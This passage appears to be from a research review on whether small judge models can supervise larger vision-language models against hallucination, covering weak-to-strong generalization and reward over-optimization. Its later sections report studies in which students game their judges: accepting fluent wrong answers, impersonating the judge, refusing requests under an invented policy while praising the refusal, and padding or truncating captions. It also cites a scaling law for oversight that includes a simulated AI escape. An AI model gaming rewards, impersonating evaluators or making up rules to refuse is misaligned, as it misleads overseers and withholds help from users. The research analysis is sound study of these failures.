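VisualPRM compares complete solutions by averaging the probabilities it gives to each step being correct. Selecting among eight solutions by InternVL2.5-78B, it raised scores on seven reasoning tests by an average of 5.9 points, with gains ranging from 0.7 points on MMMU to 12.1 on DynaMath, a mathematics test. Smaller models in the same family gained 8.4 points (8B), 8.9 points (26B) and 6.3 points (38B).

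Training the judge improved results far more than enlarging it. InternVL2.5-8B averaged 32.8 without selection and 33.0 when one of its eight solutions was chosen at random. An untrained 8-billion-parameter judge raised the average to 33.2 and an untrained 78-billion-parameter judge to 34.2, while the trained judge, VisualPRM, raised it to about 41. The untrained judges labeled most steps as correct and gave most solutions similar scores, which left little basis for choosing among them. Wang, Gao and colleagues made this comparison only with the 8-billion-parameter student.

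Without a judge, majority voting achieved 71% of the improvement seen with VisualPRM. It took the most common final answer among the eight solutions and raised the same student's average to 38.8. A judge's advantage over majority voting might be larger for image descriptions, which have no final answer to vote on, but these tests don't measure that.

Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *VRPRM*, trained another 8-billion-parameter judge, which reasons about the whole solution before it labels the steps. It had an F1 of 69.2 in detecting correct and incorrect steps, compared with 62.2 for VisualPRM. When it selected among eight solutions by InternVL2.5-38B, the average on six reasoning tests rose from 48.9 to 72.0, compared with 52.7 when VisualPRM selected. But VRPRM may not be weaker than InternVL2.5-38B at solving these problems, because Chen and colleagues built it on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking,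 a newer model that they chose for its reasoning ability. If that model can solve many of the problems itself, it can pick the solution that agrees with its own.

The smallest of these judges is ViLPRM, a 3-billion-parameter model from VILBENCH. Tu and colleagues trained it on 73,560 scored steps and had it choose among answers from four models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Average accuracy across the four was 31.5% with ViLPRM, 30.2% with the same model before this training, and 28.9% with a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family that also lacked this training. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained on over a million examples reached 30.6%. These differences are small, and the test favors judges like ViLPRM because Tu and colleagues chose its 600 questions partly because scoring individual steps helped on them.

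Another of their results is more relevant to hallucination. They divided questions from MathVerse, a mathematics test with diagrams, by whether the text or the image contained most of the necessary information. When untrained judges selected among GPT-4o's answers, its accuracy rose from 58.9% to 62.2% on the text-based questions but fell from 51.0% to 49.0% on the image-based ones. The judges were apparently better at checking the written reasoning itself than at checking it against the image. Such a judge could improve a student's mathematics without making the student's image descriptions more accurate.

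There is also some evidence from training. In *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025), preference training on a reward model's scores significantly improved the students' multimodal reasoning. But this result is again about reasoning, not hallucination.

### Hidden strong teachers

The main objection to this view is that the supervision may be indirect distillation, because several of these small judges learned from much stronger models. LLaVA-Critic learned mostly from GPT-4o and GPT-4V. GPT-4o also checked whether final answers were correct when Tu and colleagues collected the data for ViLPRM. The large model Kimi-K2.6 wrote the reasoning examples for VRPRM.

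The results on hallucination are consistent with indirect distillation. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4V scored 3.83 on MMHal-Bench, while LLaVA-OneVision 72B scored 3.61 before training. Learning to judge, which turned LLaVA-OneVision 72B into LLaVA-Critic 72B, raised its own score to 3.74, close to the 3.77 of the student trained on the critic's labels.

For developers who want cheaper labels, the source of the judge's knowledge may not matter. LLaVA-OneVision 7B did about as well after three rounds with LLaVA-Critic 7B as it did with GPT-4o. It scored 100.3 on LLaVA-in-the-Wild and 3.91 on MMHal-Bench with LLaVA-Critic, compared with 100.6 and 3.79 with GPT-4o. Xiong and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's labels for the three rounds would have cost $690. This is a good practical reason to train a small judge, but it doesn't help a developer whose student is already better than every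 available teacher.

A judge's knowledge need not come from a stronger model. The correctness labels for VisualPRM depend on reference answers, which are also available to whoever trains the best model. The step labels for VRPRM come from the same data, and Kimi-K2.6 could not override the confident ones. Kimi often failed to reproduce them. Even with the reference answer, it produced an acceptable set of judgments for only 46.8% of the solutions that contained an error. Reference answers are less useful for image descriptions, because a description can be correct in many ways and may mention details that nobody has annotated.

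Removing the teacher's explanations is another way to reduce its influence. Wang, Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-Critic-R1 on verdicts alone, discarding GPT's written reasons and evaluation criteria, so the judge had to generate its own reasoning. Its judgment still improved, which suggests it did not need to imitate GPT's explanations, although GPT-4V had supplied more than half of the verdicts.

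Li and colleagues went further by training small judges built on Qwen3-VL without any human or AI annotators. One of these judges lowered the hallucination rate of its student's captions, but only by selecting among them.

The objection applies less to the LLaVA-RLHF reward model than to most others, because people supplied its preference labels. Its underlying model was trained partly on conversations written by GPT-4, but GPT-4 wrote them from captions and object annotations, without access to the images. The reward model is also the only one of these judges whose labels were used to train a much larger student that was then tested for hallucination, though the gain was negligible.

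## The view that the student already has the ability and labels draw it out

Claim checking, image-text matching and training as a judge are all reasons a small labeler might label well. But a large student may need less from the labeler, because it may already have the right information about an image and fail to use it when it writes. The labels would then only need to show what kind of answer people want, which they could do even if a fair number of them were wrong.

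For this to work, the student must have the information in a form that training can use. It must also learn the intended behavior from the labels without learning the labeler's mistakes.

### What the student encodes but does not use

LLaVA 1.5 7B hallucinates objects in about half of its long descriptions, but it answers most direct questions about single objects correctly. This suggests that it has information it doesn't use when it writes long descriptions.

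Other evidence comes from inside the models. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) examines pictures of familiar objects in unusual colors, such as a blue banana. When a model wrongly answered "yellow", its internal vectors still encoded the blue almost as strongly as when it answered correctly. In LLaVA 1.5 13B, the encoding was even stronger when the answer was wrong. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, studied three models on twelve benchmarks. They could read the evidence for the correct answer from the middle layers, but it had little effect on the output until the last layers. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) separates errors where the evidence is missing from errors where it is present but unused, and concludes that using the evidence is the main bottleneck.

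*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) studies cases where altering an image leaves a model's answer unchanged. In each of six models, simple classifiers trained on the image encoder's output detected the alteration 66 to 71 percentage points more often than the model's answer changed. This is weaker evidence than the banana experiment, because detecting a change is easier than identifying the detail that a question depends on.

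A model may be unable to use information that a researcher can extract from it. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that many failures occur because models have trouble translating between visual and linguistic representations. They expect the mismatch to persist however large the models become. If they are right, training would have to teach the student to translate between the two, which probably requires more accurate labels than training it to pay attention to the image would.

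The problem may also be shallower than it seems. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns that a gap is not evidence of a deeper failure if recalibrating the model's output closes it. For example, if a student answers "yes" too readily, almost any labels that make it say "no" more often would improve its score, as seems to have happened with RLAIF-V.

### The original experiments with text

The idea comes from work on text-only models at OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, using small models as stand-ins for the human supervisors. They argued that a strong model has good internal representations of many tasks, so the supervisor only has to elicit abilities the model already has.

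They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and differed by up to seven orders of magnitude in the computation used to train them. The students nearly always outperformed their labelers, but by very different amounts:

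- On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap with labels from a model at the level of GPT-2.
- On chess puzzles, the share was close to zero with the smallest labelers and could exceed 40% when labeler and student were close in size.
- In reward modeling, where the student learns to predict which of two replies people prefer, it was about 10% and almost never above 20%.

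Reward modeling is the closest of these tasks to the training of vision-language models on preference pairs, and it gave the worst results.

Burns and colleagues also tried to stop the student from copying the labeler's mistakes. Their auxiliary confidence loss rewards the student for staying with its own answer:

L = (1 − α) · CE(student, labeler's answer) + α · CE(student, student's own answer)

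Here, CE is the cross-entropy, which for a definite answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the student gives that answer, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the student gives a probability of 0.8 to "there is no bench", and the labeler wrongly answers that there is one. With α at 0, training pushes the student's probability toward 0. With α at 0.75, the loss is lowest when the probability is 0.75, so the student keeps its answer. But the student would also keep a wrong answer against a correct label, so the method helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the labeler.

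With the smallest labeler and the largest student, this loss raised the median share recovered on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made smaller students slightly worse. Later results are more modest. The research group EleutherAI found consistent weak-to-strong generalization on 21 language datasets with the open models Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B. Most of its changes to the method did not help, although a variant of the confidence loss showed some promise. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports only a slight improvement from the confidence loss with GPT-2 models.

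Burns and colleagues warn that their tasks may make elicitation look too easy, because during pre-training the models had read many examples of people performing similar tasks. Most vision-language training also includes captions written by people, so multimodal students have usually seen examples of ordinary image description too. Although this prior exposure is a weakness in experiments meant to inform the supervision of superhuman models, it makes them more comparable to training a larger student on a smaller model's image descriptions.

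### Why disagreement can improve the student

If training rewards a student for matching its labeler, it seems odd that the student should end up better. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that, under certain conditions, the improvement is at least as large as the remaining disagreement between the two:

E(student − truth)² ≤ E(labeler − truth)² − E(student − labeler)²

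Each term is an average squared difference over all inputs. The left side is the student's error, the first term on the right is the labeler's error, and the last term is the disagreement between student and labeler after training.

Suppose a student rates how crowded a photograph is, and its internal vectors do not register brightness, so it must give the same rating to a bright and a dark copy of one photograph. The true rating is 6, but brightness affects the labeler's ratings, which are 5 and 9. The labeler's average squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The single rating that best fits both labels is 7, which has a squared error of 1. The average squared difference between the student's ratings and the labels is (4 + 4)/2 = 4, which equals the reduction in error. If the labeler had rated both copies 8, the student would have learned to answer 8 too, and its error would have been the same as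 the labeler's.

The student therefore loses the labeler's errors that it cannot represent and keeps the rest. In larger experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the student's gain over the labeler was close to the disagreement between the two.

The theorem assumes that the student predicts a number and that training minimizes the squared difference from the labels. The functions the student can learn must form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it. The set is convex if training adjusts only a final linear layer. The set must also contain the true function, so the student's existing representation must be able to express the right answer. A second version of the theorem relaxes this last assumption and allows for a limited number of labels, but it adds error terms.

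DPO on image descriptions does not meet these conditions. It usually changes weights throughout the network, its loss is logistic, and each label only ranks two answers. The theorem explains how a student can outperform its labeler but can't predict whether a particular vision-language model will. Disagreement with the labeler is not a good sign in itself, since a student that has failed to learn also disagrees.

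### What pre-training adds

In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) examine where the student's advantage comes from, using simple models whose errors they can calculate exactly. One of their results closely matches the elicitation view. It concerns a task with an easy part specific to that task and a hard part shared with many others. The labeler learns only the easy part, while a pre-trained student learns the easy part from the labels and retains the hard part from pre-training.

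Their other mechanisms do not require the student to have any prior knowledge. In one, the labeler has fitted the noise in its own training data because the penalty on large weights was too small. A student trained with a suitable penalty can smooth out some of that noise and do better. If the labeler's penalty was at or above the best value, the student cannot beat the labeler this way. A student can therefore outperform its labeler without drawing on hidden knowledge.

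In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider pre-training essential for language models in practice. In their mathematical model, a student that starts from random weights learns nothing useful from the available data, even with correct labels. A student that pre-training has already pointed roughly in the right direction moves closer to the truth until the labeler's bias prevents further progress.

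One test of this view used students from 154 saved stages of the pre-training of Pythia-6.9B and 317 stages of OLMo-7B, with labels from models of about 1 billion parameters. The students had to predict which replies people would find more helpful or less harmful. Students from the earliest stages did worse than their labelers, later ones did better, and the improvement then leveled off.

Students performed better when a linear classifier could more easily read the relevant concept from their vectors before training, and the relationship was close. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, it explained about 90% of the variation in performance. Part of this is unsurprising, because Yao and colleagues also trained only a linear layer on top of the frozen student. Still, the result suggests a check for vision-language models that takes little compute. If a linear classifier can't tell from a student's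 internal vectors whether an object is in the picture, weak labels are unlikely to teach the student to describe it correctly.

### Experiments with images and video

Several groups have applied the same design to visual tasks. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, trained image classifiers on labels from weaker classifiers. Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, used small classifiers to label pictures in 345 categories for CLIP. Cao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning*, trained LLaVA-OneVision 7B to rate the technical quality of videos, using labels from five specialized scoring models.

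The table gives accuracy in percent for the images and the correlation with human rankings for the videos, averaged over the five labelers. The last column is the performance gap recovered, calculated from the other figures.

| Source | Labeler and student | Test | Labeler | Student | Student with correct labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | MobileNet-V2, ResNet50 | CIFAR-100, small photographs | 66.9 | 74.7 | 80.4 | 58% |
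| Guo and colleagues | ResNet50, ViT-B | ImageNet, photographs | 80.4 | 82.5 | 83.5 | 68% |
| Li, Erfani and colleagues | ResNet-18, CLIP | Clip art | 55.2 | 72.3 | 74.3 | 89% |
| Li, Erfani and colleagues | Small classifier, CLIP | Quick drawings | 46.7 | 48.0 | 49.9 | 39% |
| Cao and colleagues | Five scorers, LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Familiar kinds of video | 0.838 | 0.837 | 0.851 | −8% |
| Cao and colleagues | Five scorers, LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Unfamiliar kinds of video | 0.525 | 0.553 | 0.577 | 55% |

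The students outperformed their labelers in most of these tests, but hidden knowledge explains some of the results better than others. It doesn't seem to explain the CIFAR-100 result, because those students were ordinary classifiers that apparently started from random weights. They probably did better because their network design was stronger. If the labeler had also trained on the images it labeled, as is common in this kind of work, its labels were more accurate than its test score suggests.

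The ImageNet student is a better example, since it had already learned from images without labels. Guo and colleagues also report that training on the correct labels together with a weak labeler's answers can beat training on the full set of correct labels alone (83.9% against 83.5% on ImageNet). With only the labeler's answers, their students scored lower than with correct labels.

The CLIP experiment fits the elicitation view best because the student can classify pictures before it receives any labels. The method stores one vector for each category and assigns a picture to the category whose vector is most similar to the picture's. Each category vector starts as CLIP's encoding of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", and training on the weak labels then adjusts it.

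On clip art, the quality of the labels hardly affected the students' accuracy. Li, Erfani and colleagues used five labelers with accuracies from 51.3% to 69.5%, and the students all scored between 71.8% and 72.5%. Even poor labels may bring out nearly everything the student knows, or the labels may have contributed little. The results can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't include CLIP's score before training. Of the six picture styles tested, the student recovered the smallest share of the gap on quick drawings, which CLIP handles poorly without further training, though that gap was only 3.2 points.

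The same experiments show when reinforcing the student's own predictions hurts. With the loss from Burns and colleagues and a new linear layer on top of CLIP's image encoder, the student scored 18.4% on infographics, well below its labeler's 31.7%. The new layer has no prior knowledge of the categories, so the loss reinforces early predictions that are unreliable.

In the video experiment, the student was a vision-language model of the kind discussed here. Cao and colleagues note that the labelers, though called "weak", were among the best video scorers available, and all had trained on human ratings. The student gained only on unfamiliar kinds of video, which may be partly because the researchers chose varied training videos from several social media platforms. Later versions of the method did much better, but they also trained on artificially degraded videos, for which the correct order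 of quality is known.

### From categories to descriptions

These experiments show that a student with better visual representations can filter out some of a labeler's mistakes. They are less informative about free description, because a classifier's label names the correct category from a fixed list, while a preference pair shows only that one whole description is better than another. The student then has to infer which of perhaps a dozen claims made the difference.

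A classifier also has no earlier words to mislead it, so none of the three experiments involves the conflict between text and image that causes many hallucinations. They therefore don't show whether weak labels can resolve that conflict. A student that writes descriptions can also avoid errors by mentioning less, which a classifier can't do because it has to answer for every picture.

*mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from vision-language models themselves. The researchers trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 existing preference pairs with ordinary DPO. Bunny hallucinated in 43.0% of its Object HalBench responses before training and 44.3% after. They then added pairs with the same answer but different images, which trained the student to give the preferred answer a higher probability with the original image than with a small crop of it. They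 also added a term that keeps the probability of the preferred answer from falling.

With these changes, the rate dropped to 27.0%. The new pairs require no labeler, because the original image always counts as better than the crop, so the student must have had visual information that ordinary DPO did not bring out. But the share of annotated objects it mentioned on AMBER also fell, from 75.6% to 67.4%, so some of the improvement came from describing less.

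### Gains that need no knowledge in the labels

On the elicitation view, the more the student can already do, the less information the labels need to contain, and in the extreme case they might contain none. If a student improved after training on meaningless labels, it would still have had a hidden ability, but its improvement would not show that a small labeler can supervise it.

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, tested this possibility in text-only models. Their student, Qwen2.5-0.5B, writes several responses to each prompt. A second model, the verifier, reads each response and computes the probability of every token given the words before it. The reward for a token is

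r = log q(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

where q is the verifier's probability. Training favors tokens that surprise the verifier less than those at the same position in the student's other responses. The verifier serves as the labeler, although it never makes an explicit judgment.

Gorbett and Shirazi trained the same student with each of eight verifiers, one of which had random weights and therefore no learned information about language. Two stronger models then compared the trained student's responses to 805 prompts with the untrained student's. Counting ties as half, the student trained with the random verifier won 55.8% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean no improvement. With every trained verifier, the student won more than 59%, and with the largest, a Gemma model with about 4 billion parameters, it won 70.0%.

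Training with the random verifier gained 5.8 points, or 29% of the 20 points gained with the best one. With 805 prompts, the sampling error is just under two points, so the effect is probably real, though results might vary by more than that between training runs. Gorbett and Shirazi relate the gain to an earlier finding that some Qwen models trained for mathematics improve even when their rewards are random. Training on a student's own responses may change their format or length in ways that a judge scores higher.

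The comparison also shows that the labeler's knowledge matters. Win rates generally rose with the verifier's size, although a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen verifier was no better than smaller Qwen models. The smallest verifier, a 270-million-parameter Gemma model about half the student's size, gave one of the weakest results but still beat the random verifier. Such comparisons between a smaller labeler and a random one are rare. However, this verifier had already been trained to follow instructions and the student had only been pre-trained, so the verifier may have been more capable at this task despite its size.

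### Controls for image descriptions

Similar controls would show how much of a reduction in hallucination depends on the labeler. Each would keep the student, images, answers and training settings from the main experiment and change only the labels.

The simplest control assigns the labels at random. In theory, the student should learn nothing from them through DPO. If m is β times the student's change in preference for one answer over the other, the average loss over the two possible labels is −½ log[σ(m)σ(−m)], which is lowest at m = 0. Any improvement must then come from side effects of the training, which can matter, as the earlier run with random labels on Qwen3-VL 2B showed.

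Another control is to always label the shorter answer, or the one that names fewer objects, as better. If each object a student mentions has a 10% chance of being false, a description with five objects contains an error 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵) and one with three objects 27% of the time. A student that learned only to be brief would appear to hallucinate much less, as in Lee's early-stopping test. Comparing a student trained on these labels with one trained on a small labeler's labels would show whether the small labeler's labels do more than shorten answers, provided the researchers also report how many real objects each student mentions.

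A third control uses the real labeler but withholds the image or replaces it with an unrelated one. If the student improves as much as it does when the labeler gets the correct image, the labeler's access to that image made no difference. This is a more demanding comparison than random labels because the labeler keeps its knowledge of language and can still favor cautious wording or reject objects that models often invent.

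In the closest existing test, Wang, Zhou and colleagues removed the images from the student's training instead. Bunny's MMHal-Bench score was similar or slightly better when it trained on the same preference pairs without images. The labels still came from GPT-4V, which had access to the images, so this doesn't show what a blind labeler would achieve. Ordinary DPO also improved the rating only from 2.11 to 2.28, which leaves little effect to explain. The same test would be more informative on a student that improved a lot, such as LLaVA 1.5 7B after RLAIF-V.

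These controls would also change how to interpret a recovered share. Suppose hallucination falls by 20 points with a large labeler, 15 with a small one and 10 with random labels. The small labeler's recovered share is 75%. But 10 points of each labeler's improvement require no judgment, so the small labeler recovers 5 of the 10 points that do, or 50%.

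## The view that a weak labeler's mistakes are learned and exploited

On this view, the student will learn the labeler's mistakes and training will make them more common. On the elicitation view, by contrast, many labels can be wrong as long as the student doesn't learn the mistakes. Training raises the probability of whatever the labeler accepts, including wrong answers that it reliably scores highly. The labeler then judges a different mix of answers than it did at the start, and it may be much less accurate on them.

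The solution behind DPO shows how a student can learn and exploit a labeler's mistakes. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the labeler's score. A smaller β lets the student move further from its starting point. Suppose a student answers a question about a photograph correctly 60% of the time, makes an obvious mistake 35% of the time and a persuasive one 5% of the time. The labeler scores these answers 0.8, 0.2 and 1.

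| | Right (%) | Obvious mistake (%) | Persuasive mistake (%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 35 | 5 | 0.60 |
| β = 0.5 | 77 | 14 | 10 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 62 | 0 | 38 | 0.88 |
| β = 0.05 | 18 | 0 | 82 | 0.96 |

The labeler helps at first because it gives obvious mistakes low scores. Once those mistakes are gone, the student can only raise its score by replacing right answers with persuasive mistakes. Researchers call this pattern over-optimization, and call exploiting a labeler's errors reward hacking. The score rises throughout, so a developer without correct labels can't use it to tell when to stop. The harm in this example depends on the persuasive mistake scoring higher than the right answer. If both scored 0.8, the student would still give 12 right answers for every persuasive mistake, however small β was.

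### Random and systematic errors

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a labeling error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. Systematic errors are much easier to exploit because a student can learn to trigger them, which it can't do with random errors.

Random errors mostly slow the student down. If a labeler accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, a right answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is

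J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With ρ⁺ at 20% and ρ⁻ at 10%, J is 0.7, so the signal is 70% as strong as with perfect labels but points in the same direction. A labeler that accepts every invented fork and rejects most other inventions might have the same error rates, but its student would keep inventing forks. Vision-language labelers probably make such errors, because they often share the student's associations between objects and scenes.

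*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) deliberately built systematic errors into the reward. Training collapsed under a rule that accepted wrong answers containing the trigger "python", and leveled off below its best under another rule triggered by "Certainly". When the "python" rule worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the student stopped exploiting the rule, which makes sense because a wrong answer with the trigger then earned only half as much on average as a right one. These results suggest that a labeler's mistakes do the most harm when they are consistent.

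### The judge-hacking experiments

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how students exploit the natural errors of a language-model judge. The study used only text. Two Qwen2.5 students, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, solved grade-school math word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters supplied the rewards, in 12 judge-student pairs.

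The training method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. At each step the student generated eight solutions to each of eight problems. The judge received the problem and one solution, without the correct answer, and classified the final answer as right or wrong. The reward depended on the probability the judge gave to "yes" relative to "no". Solutions with an above-average reward for their problem then became more probable. Training ran for 150 to 250 steps, with no penalty for moving away from the original student.

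The table shows some of the combinations and, for comparison, students trained with true rewards, which were 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Accuracy and acceptance were measured on 200 held-out problems, before training and after 150 steps. The last column covers solutions written during training.

| Judge | Student | Accuracy (%) | Solutions accepted (%) | Wrong solutions accepted (%) |
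|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 33 → 2 | 62 → 100 | 43 → 99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33 → 9 | 68 → 100 | 45 → 99 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33 → 25 | 57 → 91 | 27 → 86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33 → 33 | 47 → 58 | 16 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 61 → 43 | 78 → 99 | 56 → 98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61 → 61 | 66 → 78 | 22 → 54 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 61 → 46.5 | Not recorded | 55 → 99 |
| True rewards | 0.5B | 33 → 32 | – | – |
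| True rewards | 1.5B | 61 → 65 | – | – |

Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but accuracy stayed flat or fell. The largest average gain at any point in training was 3.7 points, about the size of the sampling error. On a larger set of 500 problems, true rewards raised the 1.5B student's accuracy by 5.4 points, so this student could learn from the method when the rewards were correct. The 0.5B student gained only 2.2 points with true rewards, which may be noise. Its failure to improve therefore can't be attributed to the judges, although its steep losses under the weaker ones can be.

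Solutions sampled during training became more accurate in 11 of the 12 combinations before getting worse. Wang examined four of these cases and found that the student was mostly choosing its likeliest answer more consistently, rather than solving problems it couldn't solve before. The wrong solutions the judges accepted were usually fluent and confident, but they set up the problem wrongly or contained an arithmetic slip. In one, the student correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge scored this solution 0.82.

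### Two accounts of what makes a judge easy to exploit

Wang compares two explanations for how soon and how deeply a student exploits its judge. In the gap account, both depend on the judge's ability relative to the student's, while in the judge account, they depend on the judge's own accuracy. If the gap account is right, a small labeler that works well with one student may fail with a stronger one.

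Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, provide a mathematical version of the gap account. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it, and give each player an Elo rating, as in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_system − E_overseer)/400))

An overseer whose rating in a particular game is 400 points below the system's wins about 9% of the time. Ratings in different games rise with general ability at different rates. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, with a chain of intermediate overseers allowed, Engels and colleagues estimate a success rate of 51.7% in debate but 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company. Success in their model therefore depends on the task as well as the gap. None of the games involves training on the overseer's judgments.

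Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) state the gap account more directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, writing that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", the policy being the student. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The student started slightly below that and peaked at 72.6%, but its accuracy then fell while its rewards kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic.

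A good argument supports the gap account. As a student improves, it stops making the errors its labeler can recognize, and a growing share of its remaining errors are ones the labeler would also make. A more capable student can also argue better for a wrong answer. A labeler's accuracy on a weak student's answers would then be weak evidence of its accuracy on a strong student's.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge further by preventing it from reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, the student exploited it faster. But this change made the judge less accurate and also widened the gap, so the result fits both accounts.

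Wang tried to tell these explanations apart by comparing judge-student pairs chosen in advance. The judge's accuracy was the chance, before training, that it scored a right solution above a wrong one. The gap was the judge's accuracy minus the student's, both in log-odds. This gap was larger for the 3B Qwen judge and 0.5B student than for the 7B judge and 1.5B student. If the gap determined how quickly a judge came to accept more wrong solutions, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long as the 7B judge. Instead, the share of wrong solutions it accepted rose halfway from its starting value to 100% in about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge. A second comparison had a similar result, with 19 steps for the 1.5B judge and 37 for the 3B judge.

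Other results also favor the judge account. Across all 12 combinations, students exploited more accurate judges less deeply, with a correlation of −0.69. The correlation with the gap was −0.30 and could well be zero. Within each model family, students exploited the larger judge less. Size was a poor predictor across families, though, since the 7B OLMo-2 judge ended up accepting 89% of the 0.5B student's wrong solutions and the 7B Qwen judge 47%.

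Twelve combinations are too few to settle the question. The gap is the judge's accuracy minus a constant for each student, so with only two students, the gap and the judge's accuracy largely rise and fall together. The difference between their correlations could be zero. Several combinations also share a judge or a student, so they are not 12 independent tests.

More importantly for small labelers, the experiment hardly covers judges weaker than the student. Only Qwen3 0.6B was smaller than its student, and it solved about as many of the problems (58.5%) as the 1.5B student did (61%). The student exploited both this judge and the 1.5B Qwen judge almost completely, so comparing them could not show whether the smaller judge was easier to exploit. Qwen3 0.6B is also from a different model family than the student.

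A student can also exploit a judge far stronger than itself, which is evidence against explaining exploitation purely by the gap in ability between labeler and student. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b as their standard of quality and trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its ratings. They then trained students with 4 to 8 billion parameters on the judges' scores. When the judges gave a score immediately, every student eventually received high scores from its judge while its ratings from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges raised the peak gpt-oss-120b rating and delayed the decline, but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the original student didn't prevent the decline either.

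The Llama 3.1 8B student trained with a judge that reasoned before scoring learned to refuse the request, invent a policy that forbade it, and praise its own refusal. Such judges had seemed to solve the problem because their students' ratings from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, but this trick worked on gpt-oss-120b. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training and preferred the student's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. A high score from a model outside the training process therefore doesn't guarantee that a gain is real.

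The results of Liu and colleagues also fit poorly with the simple view that a more accurate judge trains better students. On a fixed set of answers, the 4B judge that reasoned agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less than the 14B judge that did not, yet gpt-oss-120b rated the 4B judge's students much higher.

### Reward hacking with images

The clearest case of image captioners exploiting a vision-language judge comes from Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B to describe images, with one of two 3-billion-parameter judges scoring the captions. UnifiedReward, which had been trained on many short captions, favored brief answers, and the student's captions shrank until it wrote only ":description". The other judge, an unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-3B, favored long answers, and the student wrote long passages unrelated to the image.

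To measure the damage, Xing and colleagues had a text-only model answer questions about the images using the captions. Its average score on 11 tests was 39.9 with captions from the untrained student, 38.4 after training with UnifiedReward, and 42.5 after training with the Qwen judge. Training with the Qwen judge therefore made the captions more useful overall, despite the padding. When they instead rewarded captions that let a text-only model answer questions correctly, the average rose to 48.3, though this reward closely resembles the test. *CapRL++* (2026) describes the same problem with long and short captions for video.

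In these experiments the judge and student were the same size, and one judge was a copy of the student before training, so a judge evidently doesn't have to be smaller than its student to be exploitable. The tests measure how informative the captions are, so they don't directly show how much hallucination increased.

A more capable student may exploit a bad reward less. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. Under the crudest reward, which strongly favored refusal, a 235-billion-parameter judge used only for evaluation classed 42.6% of the 2B student's answers as reward hacking, compared with 18.3% of the 32B student's. Still, over half of the 32B student's answers were worse than before training. Most of the rewards were fixed rules, so the result is weak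 evidence about small models as labelers.

The same study shows that checking visual evidence badly can be worse than not checking it. When Yao and colleagues added a keyword test for objects in the image, reward hacking by the 2B student rose from 25.5% to 27.7%, because naming an object was enough to pass. In a separate chart task, the 235-billion-parameter model checked the evidence instead, and the rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

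### Flaws that a benchmark does not reveal

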